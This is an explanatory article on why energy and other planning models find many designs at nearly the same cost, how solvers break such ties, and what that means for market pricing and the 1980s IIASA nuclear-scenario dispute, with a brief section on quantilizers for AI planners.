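# Near-ties in planning models: exact optimization, model error and random choice among good designs

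## Why planning models find many designs at nearly the same cost

A planning model is a mathematical description of something people intend to build, such as a power grid, a water supply or a factory, with a price for every choice. A planner is a program, AI or conventional, that searches the model for the design with the best score, which usually means the lowest cost. Other designs tend to score almost as well. In large energy models, plans with very different mixes of wind farms, solar panels and power lines often cost at most one or two percent more than the cheapest plan, and the model's prices for a system built for 2050 can easily be wrong by more than that. An exact optimizer is a planner that nevertheless returns only the design with the lowest cost in the model, however small the difference.

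*An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) traces the interest in nearly tied solutions to two separate lines of work in the 1970s, one in infrastructure planning and one in agricultural economics. Energy planners have since measured these near-ties more thoroughly than anyone else, so their models are the best introduction to the subject.

### What goes into a planning model and what comes out

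The standard tool in energy planning is the capacity-expansion model, which calculates which power plants, transmission lines and storage units to build, how large to make them, and where to put them. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) uses a typical one, a model of the European grid that divides Europe into 100 regions and a year into 4,380 two-hour steps. The inputs are the electricity demand in each region at each step, the output the weather would allow from a turbine or panel there, the land available, a cap on carbon emissions, and the cost and lifetime of each technology. The outputs are the capacity of each technology in each region, the capacity of each line, and an operating schedule that meets demand at every step.

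All of this adds up to one number, the cost per year, which includes construction as yearly payments. Onshore wind costs €1,330 per kilowatt to build. With a 25-year life and 4% interest, that comes to about €85 per kilowatt a year, and upkeep adds €33.

Most large models of this kind are linear programs, meaning that every cost and every limit is a weighted sum of the decisions. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, write the general problem (with slightly different symbols) as

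$$C^* = \min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b,$$

where $x$ lists all the decisions, $c$ holds their prices, and $A$ and $b$ hold the technical and economic limits. A design that respects the limits is feasible.

The sum $c^\top x$ is the design's modelled cost. Its real cost is what it would cost if built, including harms that the model leaves out, such as polluted rivers or a blackout in weather missing from the input data. Model error is the real cost minus the modelled cost, so it is positive when the design costs more than the model indicated. Hajikazemi and Steinke divide its sources into parametric uncertainty, in inputs such as demand and fuel prices, and structural uncertainty, which comes from simplifications in the model itself. Neumann and Brown's model has considerable structural uncertainty. For instance, it leaves out reserve power and system stability,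 and it assumes that the planner knows the whole year's weather in advance. Sometimes a simplification, or a setting of the solver (the software that does the optimizing), visibly affects the resulting design. A feature that comes from the model or the solver rather than the system they describe is called a model artifact.

Two more terms are needed. The near-optimal set contains every feasible design whose modelled cost lies within a chosen margin of the lowest,

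$$\{\, x : Ax \le b, \;\; c^\top x \le (1+\varepsilon)\, C^* \,\},$$

and the margin $\varepsilon$, as a percentage of the lowest modelled cost, is the cost slack. If the cheapest design costs €100 billion, a slack of 1% admits everything feasible up to €101 billion.

### Where the flatness comes from

Part of the explanation is ordinary calculus. Consider the thickness of a power cable. A thicker cable needs more metal and wastes less electricity as heat, so its yearly cost is roughly $aA + b/A$ for a cross-section $A$, and the cheapest cross-section is the one at which the two terms are equal. A cable with $r$ times that cross-section costs $(r + 1/r)/2$ times the minimum. One that is 10% too thick therefore costs 0.45% more than the best, and one that is 20% too thick costs 1.7% more: twice the deviation, nearly four times the penalty. The same holds at the bottom of any smooth valley,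 because the slope there is zero and only the curvature is left:

$$C(x^* + \delta) \approx C^* + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

with $\delta$ the deviation and $H$ the matrix of curvatures. Read backwards, the formula means that a little slack buys a lot of room. A slack of 1% admits every cable from 13% too thin to 15% too thick.

When there are many decisions, the cost curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and the directions with the weakest curvature are mostly swaps. For example, replacing some onshore wind with enough offshore wind to supply the same energy saves about as much as it adds. If the optimal design contains both, the last unit of each must be equally good value, since otherwise shifting from one to the other would have lowered the total cost. The first swaps are therefore almost free, but later ones become expensive as the good sites run out.

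Technologies can replace one another to a large extent. In *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues (2025) modelled a European energy system with net-zero emissions at a slack of 5%. They kept only designs that stayed near-optimal in all 12 scenarios, which combined four sets of assumptions about costs and land with three weather years each. Most of the seven regions could do entirely without onshore wind, or entirely without solar power. Europe as a whole needed both, with at least about 500 gigawatts (GW) of onshore wind and 1,250 GW of solar in every design they kept. Neighbours can supply the wind or solar power that one region gives up, but only if some of them still build it. Transmission lines and storage can also replace each other, since a grid can even out the wind by moving power across the continent or by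 storing it for a calmer week. In *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, Neumann and Brown (2021) found that designs with as little new transmission as possible made up for it with more hydrogen storage and more generating capacity.

In a linear program, the feasible designs form a many-sided solid with flat faces, and the optimum sits at a corner. Each option absent at that corner has a reduced cost, which is the rise in total cost per unit of that option forced into the design. Reduced costs can be tiny. Suppose a technology missing from the optimal design has a reduced cost of €1 per kilowatt a year. Forcing in 50 GW of it adds €50 million a year, as long as that rate holds, or 0.02% of the cost of a €246 billion system. The list of what to build changes considerably, but the total cost barely changes. The optimal design shows zero capacity for a technology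 whether it is far too expensive or only €1 per kilowatt a year too expensive.

Viens and colleagues give a small example of how a slight change in the data can leave only one optimal answer. The task is to maximize $x_1$ within a triangle with corners at (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). Every point on the right-hand edge has $x_1 = 100$, so there are infinitely many optimal answers. If the corner at (100, 100) moves to (99, 100), a change small enough to come from using a different data source, (100, 1) becomes the only optimum. For a user who also cares about $x_2$, which is not part of the objective, this is the worst point on that edge, with $x_2 = 1$. Giving up 1% of $x_1$ raises $x_2$ to 100.

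Larger networks have more near-ties. Viens and colleagues point out that when two parts of a network each have several equally good solutions, every combination of those solutions may be equally good for the whole network. Three independent parts with ten equivalent layouts each give a thousand equivalent designs.

### A measured case: the European power system

Neumann and Brown put numbers on the flatness. For a European power system with no carbon emissions, the cheapest design in their model costs €246 billion a year. Offshore wind supplies more than half of its electricity, onshore wind about a quarter and solar 16%. They then fixed a slack, turned the cost into a constraint and gave the solver a new objective, such as the least possible onshore wind or the most possible battery storage. Eight slack levels from 0.5% to 10%, eight groups of technologies, two directions and three emission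 targets gave 384 designs, each of which took 6.5 hours to compute on average. For the emission-free system the limits were these:

| Cost slack | Extra modelled cost per year | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €1.2 billion | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
| 1% | €2.5 billion | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% | €9.8 billion | No onshore wind at all |
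| 7.5% | €18.5 billion | No offshore wind at all |
| 10% | €24.6 billion | No solar at all; a grid anywhere from barely reinforced to almost twice today's capacity |

The solar figures follow the square law fairly well. Removing a third of the panels requires a slack of 1%. Removing all of them is three times the deviation and requires about ten times the slack, though the slack levels are coarse and the true figure is between 7.5% and 10%. The model is linear, but it has a hundred regions whose sites vary gradually in quality, so its cost follows many short straight segments that together approximate a curve.

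Each row of the table gives the limit for one technology when all the others adjust to help, so one design cannot combine the extremes. Even at 10% slack, the emission-free system needs more than 500 GW of onshore and offshore wind combined, about two-thirds of the amount in the cheapest design, along with some hydrogen storage and some new transmission. Moving turbines between land and sea changes the total cost little, but doing without them would raise it by more than 10%.

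Other models behave similarly. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compares six studies of single European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. Even at a cost slack of 2%, wind capacity moved by as much as 47% of the optimal design's total renewable capacity, and solar by as much as 68%. These are the largest shifts in the sample and are not typical.

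### Flat compared with the model error

If a model were exact, the planner should choose the cheapest design, because €0.3 billion a year is a substantial saving. The choice is difficult because that saving is small relative to the model's error.

Suppose that three designs have modelled costs of €100.0, €100.3 and €100.4 billion, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of €5 billion. The first design then has a 35% chance of actually being the cheapest, compared with 33% for a design picked at random, so the three are tied for practical purposes. Designs whose modelled costs differ by less than the model error form a near-tie, and a problem has a flat landscape when very different designs are this close in cost. Flatness depends on the size of the model error, so a problem that is flat under a crude model can have a clear ranking of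 designs under a more precise one.

A fair objection to this arithmetic is that many errors are common to all the designs, and a common error leaves their order unchanged. For example, van Greevenbroek and colleagues assume an interest rate of 7% where Neumann and Brown assume 4%. That difference alone would raise the yearly payment on an onshore turbine by about a third, but it would also raise the payments on panels, batteries and cables. Neumann and Brown's follow-up varied the costs of five technologies between optimistic and pessimistic projections for 2050, and the cost of the cheapest system ranged from €160 billion to €220 billion a year. This €60 billion spread overstates the doubt about which design is best, because much of it would apply to every design in the set.

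A small difference in cost between two designs is meaningful only if the designs share nearly all of their error. In the three-design example, the errors of the first two designs would need a correlation above 0.998 for the €0.3 billion between them to exceed one standard deviation of the difference in their errors. Designs that rely on different technologies are unlikely to have errors that closely correlated. The projections in the follow-up put the cost of onshore wind between €73 and €109 per kilowatt a year. A slack of 0.5% allows two designs to differ by 200 GW of onshore wind, and the cost of that capacity is uncertain over a range of €7.2 billion a year. If every value in the range is equally likely, the standard deviation is about €2 billion, compared with a slack of €1.2 billion. The €2 billion does not include uncertainty in the cost of whatever replaces the onshore wind.

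### Equal in the model, unequal in reality

The choice among near-tied designs can still matter. Designs that the model cannot rank may have very different real costs, especially when the model leaves out something people care about.

*The optimal is not always the best* (de Tomás-Pascual, Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) generated 260 carbon-neutral energy systems for Portugal in 2050, all within 10% of the lowest modelled cost. It estimated each system's effects on climate change, land use, water use, ecotoxicity and materials over its whole life cycle, from mining onwards. Some designs had up to 50% lower impacts than the cheapest one. Solar panels and batteries accounted for most of the burden, particularly in water and critical materials, and designs that relied more on wind did consistently better. The 50% is a rough figure, because the impacts are also modelled and assume that each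 technology's efficiency and material needs stay at present values. Nobody has converted the difference into euros either. Still, these designs differ far more in environmental harm than in modelled cost, and that harm is part of the real cost that the modelled cost leaves out.

Price changes can also create large cost differences between designs, so the cheapest plan under one set of prices may be a poor choice under another. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) planned the transition of an industrial energy system in Germany under several possible futures for energy and carbon prices. They computed the cheapest investment plan for each future, then calculated its cost if a different future arrived. These plans cost up to 30.9% more than the best plan for the future that did arrive. A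 plan chosen to limit that worst case, which no single forecast would have selected, kept the excess to 2.2%.

### AI planners and the choice among near-ties

The same situation arises when an AI system, rather than conventional software, proposes the plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for making such plans trustworthy. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, the safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and the verifier is a checker that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the plan meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the world model being accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a plan proved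 safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a hundred-step plan is safe with probability at least 90%. They also want a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, so that optimization can stop once it does. Many plans may then pass the verifier, and some rule still has to choose among them.

One candidate is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a planner that draws at random from the best fraction $q$ of a base distribution $\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is a probability distribution over designs, which could be weighted by how likely a human engineer is to propose each one. In planning, the quantilizer would rank the designs by modelled cost.

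Whether a planner should use such a rule when many designs have nearly the same cost depends on three questions. The first is how much real cost exact optimization saves when the winner's lead is smaller than the model error, and how large its expected disappointment is, meaning the average amount by which the chosen design's real cost exceeds its modelled cost. The second is how much a random draw loses. An even draw among the three designs above has a modelled cost €0.23 billion higher than the cheapest design's on average, but the loss that matters is in real cost, and it depends on which designs are in the set. The third is which errors the draw protects against. An error common to every design affects both methods equally, but if an error makes one odd design look cheap, an exact optimizer picks that design every time and a random draw picks it only some of the time.

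## How a solver chooses among tied and nearly tied designs

When several designs in a linear program tie for the lowest modelled cost, the solver's method and settings determine which one it returns. Most energy models use either the simplex or the barrier method, and some add a finishing step called crossover.

### Two technologies at the same price

Suppose a design must provide 100 kilowatts (kW) of capacity from technologies A and B, which both cost €50 per kW a year. Every split costs €5,000 a year. The feasible designs form a line segment with a corner at each end, one all A and the other all B.

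The simplex method starts at a corner and moves to a neighbouring corner as long as that lowers the cost. In this problem, replacing one technology with the other saves nothing, so the method returns all A if it starts at the all-A corner and all B if it starts at the all-B corner. The starting corner can depend on something as arbitrary as which technology comes first in the input file.

The barrier method, also called the interior-point method, keeps away from the corners. It adds a penalty that grows without limit as any capacity approaches zero, then solves the problem repeatedly while shrinking the penalty. The textbook version minimizes

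$$50x_A + 50x_B - \mu\,(\ln x_A + \ln x_B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_A + x_B = 100$$

for smaller and smaller $\mu$. The cost is the same along the whole segment, so only the penalty matters, and it is lowest at 50 kW of each. The method therefore returns an even split. This "middle" depends on how the modeller lists the options. If A appeared twice in the input file, as two models of the same turbine, the method would return 33 kW of each entry and A would have two-thirds of the total.

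Crossover takes the barrier method's answer, pushes variables to their limits until it reaches a nearby corner, then continues with simplex steps. An even split is equally near both corners, so the order in which the software pushes the variables determines whether it reaches A or B.

If the price of B falls by one cent, to €49.99, an all-B design costs €4,999 and an all-A design costs €5,000, a difference of 0.02%. Simplex reaches all B from either corner. The barrier method moves towards B as the penalty shrinks, with 38 kW of A left at $\mu = 1$ and 9 kW at $\mu = 0.1$. It stops once its cost is provably within a set tolerance of the lowest possible cost. The provable gap here is $2\mu$, so a relative tolerance of $10^{-5}$ stops it at $\mu = 0.025$.

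| Method | A and B both at €50 | B at €49.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 100 kW of A or 100 kW of B, depending on the start | 100 kW of B |
| Barrier, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | 50 kW of each | 2.4 kW of A, 97.6 kW of B |
| Barrier, tolerance $10^{-4}$ | 50 kW of each | 19 kW of A, 81 kW of B |
| Barrier, then crossover | 100 kW of A or 100 kW of B | 100 kW of B |

Commercial solvers take larger steps than the textbook barrier method and often finish well within their tolerance, so the barrier figures are only illustrative. The simplex result is exact, and a difference of one cent determines the whole design.

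Viens and colleagues describe a three-node power grid in which two equally expensive generators can serve a demand of 100 units. The commercial solver Gurobi returned a schedule in which the first generator supplies all the power. Using only the second generator, or splitting the supply evenly, would cost exactly the same. In practice the even split has an advantage because some power is lost in the lines, which the model ignores. With those losses, a single generator can't meet the demand, and the operator has to start the other one from cold.

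### Units, computers and random seeds

Simplex also has a tolerance, by default $10^{-6}$ in Gurobi, and ignores any saving per unit below it. Such tolerances are usually absolute, so the choice of units matters. If the modeller enters costs in millions of euros, B's advantage of one cent becomes $10^{-8}$, and simplex may stay at the all-A corner and report it as optimal. Solvers rescale their input to prevent this, but energy models can be hard to rescale. *Harder, better, faster, stronger* (Bröchin et al., 2024) describes a European model whose numbers spanned almost 16 orders of magnitude, whereas Gurobi recommends at most nine. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding errors in such a model can be as large as the quantities the solver is comparing.

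*Learning to Pivot as a Smart Expert* (2023) notes that different machines solve the same equations with slightly different rounding, which changes the sequence of corners that simplex visits, even in Gurobi. Every sequence should still end at the optimum if it is unique, but if several corners tie, two computers may return different designs from the same input.

Solvers also use pseudo-random numbers for some of their internal choices, and a number called the seed determines their sequence. Bröchin and colleagues ran identical models several times, changing only the seed. The running times varied widely, mostly during crossover, which also selects the corner. They measured times rather than designs, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the seed changed the design.

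### The same cost, a different energy system

Another experiment by Bröchin and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the method affects the design. They started with three models built with the planning software Calliope, which covered Europe, the United Kingdom and Bangalore, India. They changed costs and other inputs to make 14 versions, each covering about half a year in hourly steps, and solved every version with the barrier method alone and again with crossover.

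Both approaches succeeded on 13 versions, with nearly identical costs. The largest difference in the tables of the *Harder, better, faster, stronger* preprint (2022) was two parts in a million. The designs were much less alike. Between 21% and 43% of the decision variables were above zero with crossover, compared with 41% to 84% without it. In many versions, the share was roughly twice as high without crossover.

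In one Bangalore version, the model could install capacity in 166 combinations of technology and location. The corner design used about 88 of them and the barrier design about 154, although their costs differed by only two parts in a hundred million. Some of the extra entries are traces of capacity that the barrier method leaves everywhere because it never quite reaches zero. Rounding removes these, but the barrier designs still had many more non-zero entries afterwards. The rest appear because the barrier method mixes tied designs. In a linear program, any weighted average of two tied designs is also tied, and it has capacity wherever either of them does.

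The barrier design for Bangalore also generated more of its electricity at one location and sent it to the others over power lines, while the corner design generated more locally. The preprint attributes this difference to the lines costing very little to build and nothing to use. The barrier method pushes every variable away from zero unless a cost keeps it low, so it used the lines heavily.

Either design can mislead someone who reads it as the list of what the city needs. A plant in the barrier design may be a model artifact that the system could do without at no extra cost, and a zero in the corner design does not mean that a technology is a poor choice. Bröchin and colleagues seem to have become less sure which design to prefer. In the preprint they called the corner design arguably more realistic, but in the published article they call it easier to interpret and add that the barrier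 design's greater variety might be the more realistic feature.

The barrier method failed every time on the fourteenth version, which was also of Bangalore. The modellers had given each technology a small dummy cost only to stop the solver from building capacity that would go unused. In this version, the dummy cost of power lines was almost zero and their capacity had no upper limit. The designs with nearly the lowest cost therefore formed an almost flat face that extended without end, and the barrier method, which moves toward the middle of such a face, had no point to converge to. Barrier followed by crossover did find a solution.

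Making line capacity a hundred times more expensive fixed the failure, and so did capping it. Both changes also limit how much line capacity the model can build at almost no cost, so a modeller who makes either one to help the solver may also influence the design. Bröchin and colleagues warn that it is hard to find a dummy cost that is high enough to help the solver and still realistic.

### Breaking ties on purpose

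Modellers have good reasons to want a single answer. It lets other people reproduce the result and makes scenarios easier to compare. If a carbon tax appears to move wind farms from Spain to France, the modeller needs to know that the tax caused the move and not the solver. Flat faces can also stop a solver from finishing, as in Bangalore.

One widely used model breaks ties with random numbers. PyPSA-Eur's *Configuration*, a documentation page for an open-source model of the European energy system, describes an option called "noisy costs", which is on by default. It adds a random amount between 0.009 and 0.011 to each generator's marginal cost, which is in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a random amount between 0.09 and 0.11 to the capital cost of each power line and link. The documentation does not explain why, but these additions seem to have two effects. The average of 0.01 acts as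 a dummy cost, so even wind and solar power are not entirely free. The random part, which differs by at most €0.002 per MWh between any two generators, makes an exact tie practically impossible.

The default settings also fix the random seed at 123, so an unchanged model receives the same noise on every run, and that noise favors the same options each time. The planner still optimizes exactly, but with slightly altered prices.

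The noise may not break every tie. PyPSA-Eur's default settings for Gurobi use the barrier method without crossover and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. For a system costing €246 billion a year, like the one Neumann and Brown modelled, that tolerance is about €2.5 million. At a cost difference of €0.002 per MWh, the solver would have to shift more than 1,200 terawatt-hours, about a third of Europe's yearly electricity consumption, to save that much. The barrier method can therefore stop while two nearly identical generators still share the output. The settings for HiGHS, a free solver, have a tolerance ten times looser.

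Biologists have the same problem with models of metabolism. In *manylp*, Cumbo (2026) simulated twelve species of gut bacteria for 48 hours. At each step, a linear program for each species finds the chemical reactions that maximize its growth. Exact solvers return the same growth rate but different reactions, because many combinations give the same growth. One species may release a lot of acetate or very little, and since other species feed on acetate, the choice affects every later step.

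Cumbo ran the simulation under 49 rules for choosing among the tied solutions. The final concentration of acetate ranged from 0.209 to 0.883 millimolar, a factor of 4.2, and that of butyrate varied threefold. Some of the rules were designed to find extremes, so results from ordinary solvers may vary less. The final mass of bacteria differed by up to 1.4% between a conventional solver and one fixed rule.

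Cumbo's remedy is a lexicographic rule. The solver optimizes growth first, then works through a fixed list of other objectives, without worsening any earlier one, until only one solution remains. Every exact solver should then return the same answer, though that answer still depends on the order of the list.

### Yes-or-no decisions and early stopping

Many planning problems contain decisions that a linear program cannot express, such as whether to build a line or start a power plant. Solvers usually handle these with branch and bound. They first solve the problem as if a plant could be partly on, then split it into cases with the plant on and the plant off, and discard any case that cannot beat the best complete plan found so far. The solver keeps track of that plan's cost and a lower bound on the cost of any plan. The relative difference between the two is the optimality gap.

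Closing the gap completely can take too long, so users set a tolerance and the solver stops once the gap falls below it. The solver may then return any plan within the tolerance, depending on which one it finds first. The random seed can influence which plan it finds first, so *EndoWake* (2026), a study of wind-farm layouts, repeats its main runs with five Gurobi seeds and reports the median run for each case.

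Operators of wholesale electricity markets in the United States solve a problem of this kind, called unit commitment, every day. They decide which power plants to run in each hour of the next day, given the plants' start-up costs and minimum running times. In *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) solved a test case with 1,011 generators based on PJM, a large market in the eastern United States. The cheapest schedule cost $29.488 million. The first complete schedule the solver found cost $5,405 more, and the solver could already prove that it was within 0.023% of the optimum. The operator of the Midwestern market uses a tolerance of 0.1%, so software with that setting would have stopped there.

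They let the solver continue and collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost. Two of them tied exactly for first place.

### Equal cost, unequal pay

Saving another $5,405 hardly matters to the whole system, but the choice of schedule can matter a lot to the owner of a power plant. The market price in each hour is normally the cost of one more megawatt-hour from the plants that are running, so switching one plant on or off can change what all the others earn.

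Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) identified the problem in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, when such markets were new. Using load data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric and a simplified set of 17 generating units, they found that schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual units very different profits. A company that owns every plant has no reason to care which of two equally cheap ones runs. With many owners, central scheduling may run into difficulties that do not arise with one, as Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997) point out in a companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*.

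The solvers of the 1990s could not find the true optimum for a real market. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, tested whether better software would solve the problem, using actual offers from the 276 units in the New England market. They first produced eleven schedules with the older method, all within 1.82% of the lowest cost. In each one, between 109 and 141 units earned a different amount than they would have under the optimal schedule.

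Branch and bound then passed through five other schedules before it reached the optimum. The first of these cost $398 more than the optimal $8.07 million, a difference of 0.005%. Even so, its price for the eleventh hour was $114.95 per MWh, compared with $59.72 in the optimal schedule. Two units had submitted identical costs and technical limits. The optimal schedule treated them identically, but each of the five earlier schedules ran only one of them, the same unit in four schedules and the other in the fifth. Whichever unit ran lost $90.70 per MWh before any compensation.

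Most markets compensate generators for such losses with "make-whole" payments, which cover the shortfall when a generator's revenue is less than its offered costs. In this simplified problem, the payments removed almost all the differences in profit. They worked less well in the full New England model, which includes the transmission network and more of the market's rules. Getting closer to the optimum did not reliably help either. One schedule fell only $73 short of the best possible total benefit of $10.87 million, but some of its hourly prices were still up to 4.6% too high.

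Eldridge and colleagues found even larger effects in their 100 schedules. The most expensive schedule cost only $28,324 more than the cheapest, but consumers' total energy payments ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million. The $7.7 million difference is about a quarter of the total system cost. The 100 schedules came from a single search and may not represent all those within the tolerance, so the true range could be wider. Eldridge and colleagues also note that a generator could challenge the operator's schedule as arbitrary if a cheaper one would have paid it more, although nobody had yet made that argument in court.

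They also tested a pricing rule that does not depend on the schedule, because it calculates prices as if every plant could be partly on, including plants that the operator has left off. Prices were then the same for all 100 schedules, and consumers always paid $53.7 million for energy. Individual generators still gained or lost depending on whether the solver had switched them on, but typically by amounts similar to the small differences in cost between the schedules.

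## Where the deciding cost differences come from

When a tiny lead in modelled cost decides the design, it matters where that lead comes from. It may come from an uncertain price, a cost or limit that the modeller left out, a time step or region that is too coarse, or a rule that rewards unintended behaviour. A 1980s dispute about nuclear power involved most of these.

### How a 2% lead brought in breeder reactors

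In a seven-year study involving more than 140 scientists, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, examined the world's energy supply up to 2030. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), presented a high-growth and a low-growth scenario for each of seven world regions. A linear program called MESSAGE selected the cheapest energy supply for each region. In both scenarios nuclear power supplied about 23% of the world's energy by 2030, which would have required completing a large nuclear plant every four to six days for fifty years.

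Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work on these models and ended up investigating them. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, traced much of the nuclear expansion to a difference of a few dollars. These were the model's costs for a kilowatt of steady output over a year:

| Source | Cheap uranium | Expensive uranium | Cheap uranium, nuclear 16% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
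| Hydroelectric | $85 | $85 | $85 |
| Light-water reactor | $136 | $146 | $158 |
| Breeder reactor | $143 | $143 | $166 |
| Coal | $152–154 | $152–154 | $152–154 |

The model had only two prices for uranium, $66 per kilogram until the cheap stock ran out and $110 afterwards. In the high scenario for the region containing Western Europe and Japan, the cheap stock ran out in 2005, and the cost of power from ordinary light-water reactors rose from $136 to $146. Breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, had become available five years earlier at $143. They went from being $7 more expensive than light-water reactors to $3 cheaper, a difference of 2.1%.

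From then on the model built breeders as fast as its limits allowed. The main limit was

$$y_t \le \gamma\, y_{t-1} + g,$$

where $y_t$ is the capacity added per year in period $t$. The modellers chose $g$, the starting date and the growth factor $\gamma$, which was always above 1, so the permitted additions grew exponentially. Keepin could reproduce the electricity supply by hand, taking the technologies in order of cost and using each one up to its limit. For this region's high scenario, the hand calculation matched the computer's result exactly up to 2010.

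If the breeder had cost 2.5% more, it would have lost its cost advantage. The date of the switch depended on the amount of cheap uranium, which was also doubtful. For Latin America, the modellers put 1.6% of the region's uranium in the cheap class. Keepin calculated that with 8.7% in that class, the price jump would have come after 2030 and the low scenario would have contained no breeders.

The model error was far larger than these margins. By 1982, a year after the report came out, the actual costs of both coal-fired and nuclear electricity were more than double the model's figures, after adjusting for inflation.

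### Penny switching

Energy modellers use the term "penny switching" for cases where a slight change in relative costs makes a linear program replace one technology almost completely with another. *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimisation Models* (2019) proposes softening this effect by letting each technology's unit cost vary with the amount built.

A cost change triggers the switch only if it alters the cost ranking of the technologies. A 1974 version of the IIASA model also had two uranium prices, at which light-water reactors cost $32 billion or $36 billion a year per terawatt, a larger percentage increase than in the later version. But breeders cost $31 billion and coal $46 billion, so breeders were cheapest at either uranium price, and the amount of cheap uranium made no difference. Keepin pointed out that this apparent stability would have disappeared if breeders had cost 4%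 more. In a 1975 version, the share of electricity from solar thermal plants went from zero to more than 70% as their assumed construction cost varied.

*Energy in a Finite World* did not cite these early findings. It tested electricity costs only once, by doubling all of them together, and demand fell by 8%. This test cannot reveal penny switching, because doubling every cost leaves the technologies in the same order by cost.

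Keepin's best-known test used the low-growth scenario for the United States and Canada, in which nuclear power supplied 77% of electricity in 2030 and coal supplied 8%. Keepin made nuclear power 16% more expensive and raised the ceiling on coal mining by 7%. Coal then supplied 85% of the electricity and nuclear power supplied none. A 16% increase was easy to imagine, because the model left out the cost of dismantling old reactors, and stricter safety rules or construction delays could raise the cost further.

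At the original prices, the coal and nuclear plants cost $673 billion over the whole scenario in the nuclear design and $701 billion in the coal design, a difference of 4%. When nuclear costs were 16% higher, the totals were $720 billion in the nuclear design and $718 billion in the coal design. Keepin's figures imply that the two designs tie when nuclear costs rise by about 15%, so the 16% increase was just enough to make the coal design cheaper. Without the coal ceiling, the coal design would have been in the near-optimal set even at the original prices, given a cost slack of about 4%.

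### The IIASA group's reply

Wolf Häfele had led the IIASA study, and Hans-Holger Rogner had worked on its models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984), they objected that the 7% was misleading. Keepin had raised the total coal that the model allowed over fifty years by 7%, but the whole increase fell in the last two five-year periods, and the ceiling for 2030 rose by almost 40%.

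Häfele and Rogner reran MESSAGE with nuclear power 16% more expensive and the coal limit 7% higher throughout. Nuclear plants still produced an average of 160 gigawatts (GW) in 2030, or a quarter of the electricity. Even with the 40% increase, they produced 17 GW.

They were right about the 7% and that nuclear power did not disappear. But their own rerun supports Keepin's main point, because it still showed a reversal, though a less complete one than Keepin had calculated. Coal-fired output in 2030 rose from 52 GW to 382 GW, and coal's share of electricity rose from 8% to 60%, while nuclear power's share fell from 77% to 25%.

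They also called the solutions of linear programs "flip-flop in nature" and agreed that reality mostly is not. They thought Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the model, which was to keep a large set of assumptions consistent, not to predict anything. They also thought the quarrel was really about "soft" and "hard" energy paths, an old argument over whether the world should rely on small-scale renewable energy or large power stations.

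A stronger argument in the reply was that mining and imports of coal were already at their ceilings in the region with Western Europe and Japan, so no change in price could have produced a wholesale switch to coal. Schrattenholzer (1984) explains in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* that when the study began, many experts doubted that supply could meet demand at all, so the modellers cared more about finding a feasible design than about finding the cheapest. They raised the supply limits and lowered the demand projections until the two just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization". Keepin had already described the resulting stability as a kind of pseudo-robustness. Tight limits make a result less sensitive to errors in prices but more sensitive to errors in the limits, some of which were "guesstimates" according to the IIASA report itself.

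Häfele and Rogner granted that the cost difference for breeders was small but denied that it was an artifact. Other parts of the study had concluded that the available uranium could supply light-water reactors only until 2020 or 2030, so something would have to replace them. Keepin accepted that even without the price jump, the model would still have brought in breeders in the region that includes Western Europe and Japan, but much later. If the uranium estimates were sound, breeders would have been needed at some point, and only their early date was an artifact of the model.

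Both sides then continued the dispute in the journal *Policy Sciences*, Keepin in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984) and Häfele and Rogner in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios?*.

### Missing costs and limits

Omitting one of a technology's costs can make a model favour another technology several steps away from it. In the IIASA low scenario for South and Southeast Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, cheap uranium lasted beyond 2030, so light-water reactors stayed cheaper than breeders throughout. The model still built breeders at the maximum rate from 2005.

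Keepin found the likely reason in the computer's input file. It listed coal plants built in the first 25 years at $360 per kilowatt, although the documentation gave $550, and they were also cheaper to run. Keepin suggested that these might be plants without scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke. At these prices, steady coal power cost $121 per kilowatt-year and light-water reactors cost $136, so the model built no new light-water reactors until 1995.

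The coal discount ended in 2005. By then the build-up limit, which depends on how much capacity the previous period added, stopped light-water reactors from expanding fast enough, and breeders filled the gap. Keepin calculated that breeders would not have had an important role in this region with the documented costs. If the scrubber explanation is right, they gained that role because the cost of cleaning coal smoke was left out.

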